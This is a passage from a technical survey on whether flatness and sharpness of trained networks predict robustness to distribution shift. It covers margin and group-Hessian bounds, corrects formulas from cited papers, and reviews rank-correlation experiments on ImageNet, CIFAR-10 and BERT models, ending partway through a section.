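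A bound that depends only on flatness must hold for the worst model of a given flatness. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) studies networks learning functions that depend on a few directions of the input. It proves that any bound covering every minimum whose Hessian trace is below some threshold becomes vacuous once the threshold is high enough. This result concerns data from the training distribution, and a shift can only make the error harder to bound.

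Sharp solutions can also generalize well. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) trained classifiers on synthetic problems whose decision boundary they could tighten, and found that sharpness could rise as the boundary tightened even when the models generalized perfectly. A bound that grows with sharpness would be loose for those models, though still valid.

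Even if Zou and colleagues' theorem applied to deep networks, ranking models by $\kappa$ would give the same order as ranking them by their bounds only if the other quantities were equal. The training loss, the distance $r$, the smoothness constant $c$ and the multiplier $n'$ can all differ between models. In the bound of Zhang and colleagues, the discrepancy is the same for every model with a given architecture, so it does not affect how those models rank. The rest of the bound is computed from the training data and the weights, so the bound ranks the models in the same order for sketches as for a new hospital's X-rays. If the true orders differ, the bound's ranking is wrong for at least one of the two.

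## Spectral and margin bounds for a single group

The bounds so far concern a model's error on a whole dataset. Predicting which groups a change will hurt most requires quantities that differ between groups at the same weights. One such quantity is the margin, which is the logit of the correct label minus the largest logit of any other label. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong.

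### Dividing the weight norms by the margin

The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Rectifiers never move two signals further apart, so multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers limits how far a network's output can move per unit of movement in its input. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved that, with high probability and apart from a smaller sampling term,

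$$\text{error} \le \hat e_\gamma + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{B\,R}{\gamma\sqrt n}\right).$$

Here $\hat e_\gamma$ is the fraction of the $n$ training examples whose margin is at most $\gamma$, and $B$ is the length of the longest input. The factor $R$ is the product of the spectral norms, times a correction for how each layer's weights are spread out. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

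The margin means little unless it is divided by the norms. Scaling up all the logits enlarges every margin without changing the decisions. If the scaling comes from the last layer's weights, $R$ grows by the same factor, so the ratio of the margin to $R$ stays the same. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound using the margin alone would be invalid, because scaling up the weights would shrink the bound.

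Bartlett and colleagues checked the ratio by training AlexNet, an image classifier, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. Both the product of spectral norms and the gap between test and training error were larger with random labels. The product kept growing during training after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth.

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) derives a similar bound by perturbing the weights, which makes the connection to sharpness explicit. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the error of a network with random noise in its weights. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the bound includes a penalty of $\|w\|^2/2\sigma^2$, so a network that tolerates more noise gets a smaller bound. To extend the bound to the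 original network, the proof requires that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every output by less than $\gamma/4$. The gap between any two outputs then changes by less than $\gamma/2$, so an example with a margin above $\gamma$ keeps its predicted label.

How much noise is that? Suppose a network has $d$ layers with weights $W_i$, and each layer changes by a matrix $U_i$ whose spectral norm is at most $1/d$ of the layer's own. Neyshabur and colleagues prove, by following the error through one layer at a time, that the output moves by at most

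$$e\,B\left(\prod_{i=1}^d \|W_i\|\right)\sum_{i=1}^d \frac{\|U_i\|}{\|W_i\|},$$

where $e$ is about 2.72. In the two-weight network with output $uv$, raising both weights from 1 to 1.1 raises the output by 0.21, and the formula allows 0.54. Only relative changes appear in the sum, as in adaptive sharpness, so rescaling the layers makes no difference. They then choose the largest $\sigma$ that keeps this movement below $\gamma/4$ and substitute it into the penalty, which is how the product of norms over the margin ends up in the bound.

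The bound is too loose to be useful in practice. For example, a network might have three layers of 100 units, inputs of length 1, spectral norms of 1, squared weights that sum to 10 in each layer, and a generous margin of 1. With the constants from the proof, the bound on its error drops below 100 percent only with more than about 2.7 billion training examples. Neyshabur and colleagues say that PAC-Bayes bounds computed numerically by other researchers are much tighter.

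Both theorems assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution. They can still be applied to subpopulation shift, because the inequality holds for all networks at once, regardless of which examples the network trained on. It can therefore be applied to a single group's $n_a$ training examples to bound the error on new members of that group. If every group has such a bound, so does every mixture of them. But small groups get poor guarantees. In Waterbirds, the last term of Bartlett and colleagues' bound is about 8 times larger for the smallest group than for the largest at the same margin.

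The spectral norms are the same for every group because all groups share one set of weights. The bound can differ between groups only through their margins, input lengths and sizes. A bound that describes in more detail how a group responds to changes in the weights has to use derivatives computed on that group's data.

### The loss rise of one group when the weights move

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derived such a bound to explain why pruning costs some groups more accuracy than others. Write $L_a$ for the average loss over group $a$, $g_a$ for its gradient and $H_a$ for the group Hessian, both taken at the shared trained weights. If pruning changes the weights by a vector $\delta$ of length $D$, the Taylor expansion gives

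$$L_a(w+\delta)-L_a(w) = g_a^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_a\,\delta + O(D^3).$$

The slope contributes most when $\delta$ points along the gradient, where $g_a^\top\delta$ equals $\|g_a\|D$. The curvature contributes most when $\delta$ points along the top eigenvector, where $\delta^\top H_a\delta$ equals $\lambda_{\max}(H_a)D^2$. Taking both maxima gives the group bound:

$$L_a(w+\delta)-L_a(w) \le \|g_a\|\,D + \tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}(H_a)\,D^2 + O(D^3).$$

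A bound for a single group has to include the gradient term. Training brings the average gradient across groups to zero, but one group's gradient can still be far from zero if the other groups' gradients cancel it.

Suppose the weights move by $D=0.2$. For a group with a gradient of length 0.1 and a top eigenvalue of 2, the bound without its higher-order terms is $0.02+0.04=0.06$. For a group with a gradient of length 0.5 and a top eigenvalue of 20, it is $0.1+0.4=0.5$. Most of the difference here comes from the curvature term. For small enough steps, the gradient term contributes more, because it shrinks in proportion to $D$ while the curvature term shrinks in proportion to $D^2$. In the second group, the two terms are equal at $D=0.05$.

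As with the earlier upper bounds, the groups' actual loss changes could be in the opposite order to their bounds. If $\delta$ points against the second group's gradient, in a direction with no curvature, that group's loss falls by 0.1. There is also no particular reason for pruning to move the weights in the steepest direction. Suppose that group's Hessian has a trace of 1,000 and the network has 11 million weights. A step of length 0.2 in a random direction then raises the loss through curvature by about 0.000002 on average, compared with 0.4 in the bound.

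The bound's usefulness also depends on how large $D$ gets. Deleting 400 weights of size 0.01 moves the weights by 0.2, but deleting a million of them moves the weights by 10. At that distance, the bound for the first group in the example is 101, while guessing at random among five classes gives a cross-entropy loss of only 1.6. Tran and colleagues' experiments removed between 30 and 90 percent of a network's weights, so I would read the bound there as showing which quantities matter, not as a forecast.

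Nelaturu, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *On The Fairness Impacts of Hardware Selection in Machine Learning*, apply the same inequality to a change of hardware. They trained the same network on four types of GPU, with random seeds and data order fixed, and compared each group's loss across the trained networks. Here $D$ is the largest distance between the weights from a reference GPU and those from another.

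Their version bounds the absolute change in loss, so it must cover falls as well as rises, but the top eigenvalue limits only rises. Suppose a group's gradient is zero and its Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −5. With $D=0.2$, the loss can rise by at most 0.02 but can fall by 0.1, and the printed bound is 0.02. Replacing the top eigenvalue with the Hessian's spectral norm, which for a symmetric matrix is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, corrects the bound.

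Nelaturu and colleagues report that the bound was close to the observed changes and that the third-order term was negligible. This can't be true of separately trained networks in general. In the two-weight network, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output and loss. But they are about 9 apart, so the curvature term at (1, 1) allows the loss to rise by 164.

Neither use of the bound involves new data. If a hospital runs an unchanged network on its own patients, $D$ is zero, so the right-hand side is also zero, however much the loss rises. Applying the bound to a distribution shift would first require rewriting the shift as a weight change, with the restrictions that brings.

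### Deriving the link between margin and curvature

Tran and colleagues use a second inequality to explain why one group can have a larger top eigenvalue than another. It relates the eigenvalue to how close the group's examples lie to the decision boundary. Nelaturu and colleagues repeat this inequality. Both papers write $f$ for the network's output without distinguishing the logit from the probability, so it is safer to derive the result again.

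Take a classifier with two labels, $y=0$ and $y=1$. Let $z$ be its logit and $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ the probability it gives to label 1. The cross-entropy loss on one example is

$$\ell = \ln(1+e^{z}) - yz .$$

Its first derivative with respect to $z$ is $p-y$ and its second derivative is $p(1-p)$. Since $z$ depends on the weights, the chain rule gives the gradient $(p-y)\nabla z$, and differentiating once more gives

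$$\nabla^2\ell = p(1-p)\,\nabla z\,\nabla z^\top + (p-y)\,\nabla^2 z .$$

The part with $p(1-p)$ is the Gauss–Newton part described earlier. The part with $p-y$ comes from the curvature of the logit, so we call it the logit-curvature part.

The Gauss–Newton part has a single nonzero eigenvalue, $p(1-p)\|\nabla z\|^2$. The largest eigenvalue of a sum is at most the sum of the largest eigenvalues, so averaging over the group gives

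$$\lambda_{\max}(H_a) \le \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i\in a}\Big[p_i(1-p_i)\,\|\nabla z_i\|^2 + |p_i-y_i|\,\|\nabla^2 z_i\|\Big],$$

where $\|\nabla^2 z_i\|$ is a spectral norm. The papers have the top eigenvalue of $\nabla^2 f$ in that place, which fails when $p-y$ is negative. Let a network have one weight $w$, set to 0, and a logit of $-2.5w^2$. For an example with $y=1$, the gradient of the logit is 0, its second derivative is −5 and $p$ is 0.5. The loss has a curvature of $(0.5-1)(-5)=2.5$, whereas the printed formula allows at most −2.5.

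The inequality also fails if $f$ is the probability, as Nelaturu and colleagues define it. With $z=w=0$ and $y=1$, the true curvature is 0.25. The derivative of the probability is also 0.25 and its second derivative is 0, so the upper bound is only $0.25\times0.25^2$, or about 0.016. Because $p-y$ and $p(1-p)$ are derivatives with respect to the logit, the other derivatives in the formula must be derivatives of the logit.

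With these repairs, the inequality links curvature to the decision boundary. The factor $p(1-p)$ peaks at 0.25 when $p=0.5$ and falls towards zero as the classifier becomes certain. Tran and colleagues conclude that groups far from the boundary, which they describe as generally accurate, have smaller Hessians and lose less accuracy after pruning.

The link between curvature and margin depends on the loss. For squared error, $(z-y)^2$, the second derivative with respect to the logit $z$ is 2 at every margin. *Flatland* (2026) compares squared error with cross-entropy for networks with $K$ outputs. One block of the Hessian keeps sharpness above $2/K$ under squared error, but this lower bound drops to zero under cross-entropy.

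### A confidently wrong group looks flat

Neither $p(1-p)$ nor $\nabla z$ depends on $y$. The Gauss–Newton part therefore measures how certain the classifier is and has the same value whether the classifier is right or wrong.

The consequence is easiest to see in a linear model, $z=w^\top x$, with inputs of norm 1. The gradient of the logit is $x$, the logit-curvature part is zero, and the Hessian for one example has one nonzero eigenvalue, $p(1-p)$. In the table, $y=1$ and each row represents a group of identical examples. The table includes the group bound for $D=0.2$.

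| Probability of the correct label | Loss | Gradient length | Top eigenvalue | Bound on the loss rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.105 |
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.196 |

The group that the model gets confidently wrong has the same curvature as the group it gets confidently right, but almost 200 times the loss. A low margin therefore means high curvature only when the margin is close to zero, because a large negative margin gives low curvature, just as a large positive one does.

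The group bound still holds. It is largest for the misclassified group because of the gradient, and in this model it is almost equal to the rise in loss that the worst step of length 0.2 would cause. But robustness can't be inferred from the eigenvalue alone.

Unlike loss, accuracy changes only when a decision flips. A step of length 0.2 can change a logit by at most 0.2, so it can flip only decisions with $p$ between about 0.45 and 0.55. These decisions have high curvature, and some may flip from wrong to right. The confidently wrong group has low curvature, although its accuracy is already zero. An engineer can therefore use $p(1-p)$ to help find decisions that pruning might alter, but it doesn't reliably identify the group with the worst accuracy.

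Even at an exact minimum of the training loss, two groups can have the same Hessian and very different error rates. Suppose the model sees only one feature, which equals 1 for everybody, and that 99 percent of people have label 1 while the other 1 percent have label 0. The loss is lowest when the model gives everyone a probability of 0.99 of having label 1. The model then misclassifies everyone in the minority, with a loss of 4.6, and makes no errors on the majority, whose loss is 0.01. Both group Hessians have the single entry 0.0099. This example is a simplified and exaggerated version of what a spurious correlation can do to a small group.

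The model in this example is also perfectly calibrated overall, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the label frequencies, but it is not calibrated within either group. If it were calibrated within a group, that group's curvature would be linked to its error. Among a group's examples with predicted probability $p$, a calibrated classifier has error rate $\min(p,1-p)$, and $p(1-p)$ is always between half that rate and the full rate. In the linear model, the trace of the group Hessian is the average of $p(1-p)$, so the group's error rate would be between one and two times the trace. This bound may fail under distribution shift, which tends to worsen calibration.

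Comparing the gradients with the curvature reveals the problem. In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) find that Hessian-based estimates of the gap between training and test loss are reliable only for models that are not overly confident. Their analysis uses the average squared length of the per-example gradients, divided by the trace of the Hessian. This ratio is 1 under calibration and some further conditions, and it grows without limit if a model makes mistakes with high confidence. In the example above, it is exactly 1 over the whole population, 0.01 for the majority and 99 for the minority. Anyone who measures group curvature with labelled data could also report this ratio with little extra computation.

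The same effect can make a more accurate model sharper than a less accurate one. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, trained logistic regression on handwritten digits with three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. As the penalty grew, validation accuracy rose from 93.5 to 94.0 to 94.1 percent, while the top eigenvalue rose from 12.3 to 14.2 to 15.8. Smaller weights give smaller logits and less certain predictions, so the more accurate models were sharper. The differences in accuracy are small, and the validation data had no distribution shift.

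The same problem affects attempts to treat groups more equally. Nelaturu and colleagues add a penalty during training when groups differ in average closeness to the decision boundary, which for two classes is $2p(1-p)$. In the one-feature example, both groups have the same $p$, so the penalty is zero even though one group has no correct predictions. Tran and colleagues instead penalise differences between the groups' losses, which are 4.6 and 0.01 in this example, so their penalty would not be zero.

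### When logit curvature restores the link

For a confidently wrong example, $p(1-p)$ is nearly zero but $|p-y|$ is nearly 1, so the logit-curvature term has almost its full weight. This term is zero in a linear model, but in a network with several layers the logit curves because the weights multiply one another.

In the earlier example with a 99 percent majority and a 1 percent minority, we can replace the single weight with two, so that the logit is $uv$. The loss is still lowest at $p=0.99$, which requires $uv=4.6$, and we choose $u=v=2.14$. The Gauss–Newton part is the same for both groups, with an eigenvalue of 0.09 along the direction in which $u$ and $v$ grow together. The matrix $\nabla^2 z$ has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. In the loss Hessian, its coefficient is 0.99 for the minority and −0.01 for the majority.

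| Group | Loss | Top eigenvalue, one weight | Top eigenvalue, two weights | Trace, two weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, always right | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Minority, always wrong | 4.61 | 0.0099 | 1.08 | 0.09 |

The minority's top eigenvalue is now 13 times the majority's, although the predictions are the same as before. The Hessian for the whole population doesn't show this difference, because the minority's logit-curvature part, weighted by 1 percent, exactly cancels the majority's, weighted by 99 percent. The minority's other eigenvalue is −0.99, so its loss can also fall quickly if the weights move along the corresponding eigenvector. This is another reason to use the spectral norm when bounding absolute changes.

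*Trajectory Alignment* (2023) proves that the eigenvalues of $\nabla^2 z$ come in pairs with opposite signs in any two-layer linear network with one output, not just the one with two weights. The logit-curvature part therefore contributes positive curvature in some direction, whatever the sign of $p-y$.

Deeper networks allow a more general argument, provided they use rectifiers and have no bias terms. Multiplying all the weights of such a network by $c$ multiplies the logit by $c^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025) sets out the identities that follow, which go back to Euler. Differentiating once with respect to $c$ gives $w^\top\nabla z = Lz$, and differentiating twice gives $w^\top\nabla^2 z\,w = L(L-1)z$. Substituting these into the Hessian gives the curvature of one example's loss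 along the direction of the weight vector:

$$\frac{L^2\,p(1-p)\,z^2 + L(L-1)\,(p-y)\,z}{\|w\|^2}.$$

The top eigenvalue is at least as large as the curvature in any one direction, so this expression is a lower bound on it. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) uses the same direction to bound sharpness from below. The factor $(p-y)z$ is positive when the classifier is wrong and negative when it is right. With 18 layers, a squared weight length of 1,000 and a logit of 4 in absolute size, the expression is about 1.3 for a wrong prediction and 0.07 for a right one. With $L=1$, the term containing $(p-y)z$ vanishes and the expression reduces to the linear model's. The group's lower bound is the average of this expression over its examples, so a group needs enough confident errors to outweigh the negative contributions from its correct predictions.

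Most modern networks have biases or normalisation layers and do not scale in this way, so the formula may not hold for them. The logit-curvature part can also be small. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) proves that in wide networks with a linear output layer and weights near their random starting values, the spectral norm of $\nabla^2 z$ shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width, while the gradient of the logit keeps its size. Such a network behaves like the linear model, so the loss can again look flat on groups that it gets confidently wrong.

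Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, compared the two parts of the Hessian in larger networks. During training, they multiplied each part by the normalised loss gradient and compared the lengths of the resulting vectors. In image classifiers the lengths were comparable for most of the run. In language models the Gauss–Newton part dominated, and they note that making predictions more certain can shrink this part whether or not the predictions are correct. They measured only along the gradient direction and over all the training data together, so their results do not show how large the logit-curvature part is for any one group.

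In a rectifier network, the top eigenvalue of a group's Hessian can reveal that the model is confidently wrong on that group, but the trace cannot. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, show that the diagonal of the Hessian's logit-curvature part is zero in these networks, because the output is piecewise linear in each single weight. That part therefore adds nothing to the trace, which is why both groups in the last table have a trace of 0.09. Swapping every label in a group after training would not change the trace of that group's Hessian.

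## Comparing many trained models: does sharpness rank them by robustness?

Bounds don't show whether sharpness correctly ranks models by robustness, but researchers can test this directly. They train many models, measure each one's sharpness on the training data and its error on shifted data, and check how well the two rankings agree. If flatter models are more robust, they should have lower error on the shifted data.

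### Counting pairs of models

The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$. To compute it, one takes every pair of models and notes whether the sharper one also has the higher error. For $M$ models with sharpness $s_i$ and error $t_i$,

$$\tau=\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sign}(t_i-t_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(s_i-s_j).$$

Without ties, Kendall's $\tau$ between sharpness and error is the fraction of pairs in which the sharper model has the higher error, minus the fraction in which it has the lower error. A $\tau$ of 0.4 means that the flatter model has the lower error in 70 percent of pairs, and a $\tau$ of −0.4 means that it does in 30 percent. For 50 independent models whose sharpness is unrelated to their error, $\tau$ falls between −0.19 and 0.19 by chance about 95 percent of the time. For 200 models, the range is −0.09 to 0.09.

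In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguished two hypotheses. Under the strong hypothesis, sharpness is highly correlated with error, so it might cause the error. Under the weak hypothesis, the flattest models generalize well, but some sharp models may too. If the weak hypothesis holds, an engineer who needs only one good model can pick the flattest. A low $\tau$ is evidence against only the strong hypothesis, since the three flattest models in a pool could all be excellent even if the rest were in random order.

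### The 2023 comparison

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared only models with the same architecture and training set, and measured sharpness on the same training examples for each. Their main measure was a version of worst-case adaptive sharpness that lets each weight change by at most a small fraction of its own size. They computed it with and without normalising the logits.

One pool contained 56 vision transformers, networks that treat an image as a sequence of patches. Other researchers had trained them from scratch on ImageNet with different amounts of weight decay, dropout and augmentation (random changes to the training images). The models' test errors ranged from 21.8 to 37.2 percent. The models in a related pool were first pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with about 21,000 categories. The third pool contained 72 models: CLIP, which OpenAI pretrained on a huge set of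 captioned images, and 71 versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings.

The table gives $\tau$ between error and sharpness, with sharpness measured by allowing each weight to change by up to 0.2 percent. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of photographs that resembles the original test set, and ObjectNet shows objects from odd angles and in odd places.

| Models | Logits | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet |
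|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Normalised | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| From scratch | Raw | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.41 | −0.45 |
| From ImageNet-21k | Normalised | −0.48 | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.44 |
| From ImageNet-21k | Raw | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| From CLIP | Normalised | 0.04 | −0.10 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
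| From CLIP | Raw | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 | −0.51 |

None of the correlations between sharpness and error on shifted data is clearly positive, and many are clearly negative. Flatter CLIP models did worse on shifted data, even though sharpness was almost unrelated to their error on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A with raw logits, in 79 percent of pairs of CLIP models, the flatter model had the higher error.

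Another measure, average-case sharpness with normalised logits, did better for the transformers trained from scratch. At a radius of 0.1, its correlations were 0.39 on ImageNet-R, 0.43 on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.29 on ImageNet-A, all well beyond chance. But for the models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the same measure at the same radius had correlations between −0.14 and −0.08 on the shifted sets. An engineer would therefore need to know in advance which pools of models the measure works for.

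Among the models trained from scratch, worst-case sharpness with normalised logits mostly separated those that used dropout and a related method from those that did not. Within each group, models with more weight decay fairly consistently had lower error on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, but sharpness did not reflect this difference.

The language experiment used 50 versions of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The shifted test, HANS, checks whether models rely on shared words to make that judgement. For example, "The lawyer saw the judge" and "The judge saw the lawyer" use the same words, but neither implies the other. The 50 models differed only in their random seed and were about equally accurate on MNLI, but their error on one part of HANS ranged from 45 to 95 percent. Worst-case sharpness with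 normalised logits had correlations of −0.09, −0.14 and −0.21 with error on the three parts of HANS, and 0.04 with error on MNLI. On the part with the widest range of errors, all 12 combinations of measure and radius gave negative correlations, down to −0.58.

Many of these models had not reached zero training error, so slope could have affected their worst-case sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNet-18s, which are convolutional networks, and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and analysed only those with at most 1 percent training error. For each architecture, they tried 48 combinations of sharpness definition and radius. Among the transformers, sharpness correlated negatively with error on corrupted images for 47 of the 48 combinations, and the lowest correlation was −0.63. Among the ResNets, half of the correlations were positive, but none exceeded 0.24.

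Adaptive sharpness solves the rescaling problem, but it did not rank the models by robustness any better than plain sharpness here. For the ResNets, all 16 versions of plain sharpness had weakly positive correlations with error on corrupted images, while all eight versions of average-case adaptive sharpness with raw logits had negative correlations, between −0.18 and −0.56.

The experiments did not consistently support the weak hypothesis either. With raw logits, the flattest ImageNet models trained from scratch tended to have the highest error, and many CIFAR-10 transformers had the same test error despite a tenfold difference in sharpness.

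### The learning rate as a confounder

Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that the learning rate explains why flatter CLIP models do worse on shifted data. A small learning rate changes the pretrained model only a little, so the model keeps most of the features that CLIP learned from its much larger dataset, and those features are more robust to shifts. A small learning rate also tends to leave the model sharper, because training with large steps can't settle where the curvature is high. The sharper models would then be more robust even if sharpness itself had no effect.

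A network trained from scratch has no pretrained features to lose, and a large learning rate can make it more accurate. Because larger learning rates are also linked to lower sharpness, flatter models would then look better. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, adaptive sharpness fell as the learning rate rose, especially among models with the same augmentation settings.

Batch size, momentum and, in networks with normalisation layers, weight decay can act in the same way, because they affect how noisy the training steps are. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* describes a trade-off in which strong noise tends to lead to wide basins and weak noise to deeper ones with lower loss. Kwon and colleagues varied several of these settings, so the correlation they found on ordinary test data may largely reflect the amount of noise in training.

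The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation across the 72 CLIP models. A better test would compare many models fine-tuned with the same learning rate. The explanation also can't account for the BERT results, because those models had the same settings except for the seed.

### Two sharpness measures, two norms

Even without a confounder, researchers would have to choose a sharpness measure. Andriushchenko and colleagues use a diagonal linear network to show why this choice is difficult. The network is a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights, $\beta_i=u_iv_i$, so it resembles the earlier two-weight network repeated once per input feature.

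Let $X$ be the matrix of inputs and $y$ the vector of targets, and let the loss be $\tfrac12\|X\beta-y\|^2$. Suppose also that $X^\top X$ is the identity matrix, so that the features are uncorrelated and have the same scale. When the loss is zero, the Hessian splits into one block for each coefficient:

$$\begin{pmatrix} v_i^2 & u_iv_i\\ u_iv_i & u_i^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of this block are 0 and $u_i^2+v_i^2$. The trace of the whole Hessian is the sum of $u_i^2+v_i^2$ over the coefficients, and the top eigenvalue is the largest of these values. Both have the rescaling problem described earlier.

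To solve this problem, one can scale the perturbation of $u_i$ by $\sqrt{|u_i/v_i|}$ and the perturbation of $v_i$ by $\sqrt{|v_i/u_i|}$. All four entries of the block then have size $|\beta_i|$, and its eigenvalues are 0 and $2|\beta_i|$. Half the trace and half the top eigenvalue are now

$$\sum_i|\beta_i|=\|\beta\|_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_i|\beta_i|=\|\beta\|_\infty .$$

Average-case and worst-case sharpness have therefore become two different norms of the same predictor, and they can rank predictors in opposite orders.

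| Coefficients | Average-case measure | Worst-case measure |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 1 |

If the true rule depends on only a few features, a small sum of absolute coefficients is a good sign, and the average-case measure is the better guide. If it depends on all features about equally, the worst-case measure is better. The choice depends on the data, and nobody knows the equivalent property of ImageNet that would decide it.

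The assumption about $X^\top X$ can't hold when there are fewer examples than coefficients, which is the only case where several different predictors can fit the data perfectly. The average-case result still holds there, because the trace requires only that the diagonal entries of $X^\top X$ equal 1, but the worst-case expression becomes a lower bound.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 of these networks on a problem in which 90 percent of the 200 true coefficients were zero. The rescaled trace tracked the sum of absolute coefficients well, but the rescaled top eigenvalue could rank the networks in the opposite order. Even with a suitable measure, the correlation with test loss was only about 0.8.

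### Networks that are sharper and more robust

In October 2025, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis compared training recipes with tighter controls. They trained each network from ten random seeds, and for each seed every recipe started from the same weights and used the training data in the same order. The recipes added weight decay, augmentation or sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to a plain baseline. The table gives each recipe's averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Higher relative flatness means a sharper solution, and calibration error is the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy.

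| Recipe | Relative flatness | Test accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35 | 72.0 | 0.186 | 58.6 |
| Weight decay | 60 | 72.1 | 0.174 | 58.6 |
| SAM | 75 | 79.4 | 0.108 | 66.3 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 89 | 80.2 | 0.096 | 67.1 |
| Augmentation | 2,903 | 88.6 | 0.077 | 68.8 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 4,971 | 90.8 | 0.014 | 71.4 |

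The flattest recipe has the lowest test accuracy and the worst calibration, and the sharpest is the best on every measure. In 14 of the 15 pairs of recipes, the sharper one is more accurate on corrupted images, which gives a $\tau$ of −0.87 between sharpness and error. The advantage over the baseline is statistically significant for every recipe except weight decay alone, which improves only calibration. Results are broadly similar for vision transformers and for VGG-19, another convolutional network.

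However, the recipes with augmentation fit the training data less closely. Adding the gap between training and test accuracy to the test accuracy gives a training accuracy of 100 percent for the four recipes without augmentation, 99 percent with augmentation, and 98 percent with augmentation and SAM. For a vision transformer with augmentation, it was only about 74 percent, and relative flatness rose from 347 to 38,466. Under cross-entropy, curvature shrinks towards zero as the probabilities a network assigns to its training labels approach 1. The sharpness measures did not normalise the logits, so much of the hundredfold difference in the table could come from differences in these probabilities.

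The recipes without augmentation are easier to compare. Training accuracy was perfect with and without SAM, but SAM roughly doubled relative flatness (higher values mean a sharper network) and raised accuracy on corrupted images by almost 8 points. The effect depended on SAM's radius. The smallest radius gave networks that were flatter than the baseline and slightly more robust, while the largest gave networks that were much sharper and less robust, with 52.8 percent accuracy on corrupted images. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that no single level of sharpness is best. Their results are strong evidence against choosing the flattest network, but they don't support choosing the sharpest one either.

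### When a flatness measure changes but the predictions do not

Computing relative flatness exactly takes a lot of computation, so some researchers use an upper bound on it instead. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that this bound can change while the network's predictions stay the same. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights per class. Adding the same vector to every row shifts all the logits for an input by the same amount, so the probabilities do not change. But the bound is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In a classifier with one feature and two classes, changing the weights from 1 and −1 to 11 and 9 multiplies the bound by 101 and leaves every prediction the same.

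Any ranking of models by this bound could therefore be wrong, though Opazo does not say how often large changes of this kind happen in ordinary training. The problem does not affect the table above, because Mason-Williams and colleagues used the exact formula, whose value stays the same when the same vector is added to every row.

Opazo also examines a robustness certificate that other researchers derived from the same bound. The certificate is meant to guarantee that small input changes cannot raise the loss by more than a stated amount. Its derivation assumes that the slope of each example's loss is zero at a minimum, but only the average slope over the training examples has to be zero there. In Opazo's counterexample, three training examples all have the input 1, and two have label 1 and one has label 0. The best possible model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. Changing the input of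 an example with label 1 from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the certificate's limit of 0.000011.

The same problem appears in trained networks. Opazo ran 2,048 test images through five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and moved the features just before the last layer by 0.1 percent of their length in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The median contribution of the slope was 10.6 times the curvature term from the certificate. Opazo repairs the certificate by adding the slope back and replacing the flatness bound with the largest distance between two rows of the last layer.

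Sharpness might fail to rank models by robustness because a measure based only on the Hessian leaves out the slope of each example's loss, which matters more than its curvature when the shift is small enough. This explanation comes from work that did not compare many models.

### Studies in which flatter models were more robust

Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, trained small transformers to classify jets, the sprays of particles from collisions, as coming from either gluons or W bosons. One version used an ordinary loss. The other added a penalty for changing its output under a Lorentz boost, which describes the jet from the viewpoint of a moving observer. The penalty reduced the top eigenvalue to 7.9 percent of its value in the ordinary version and the trace to 11.9 percent.

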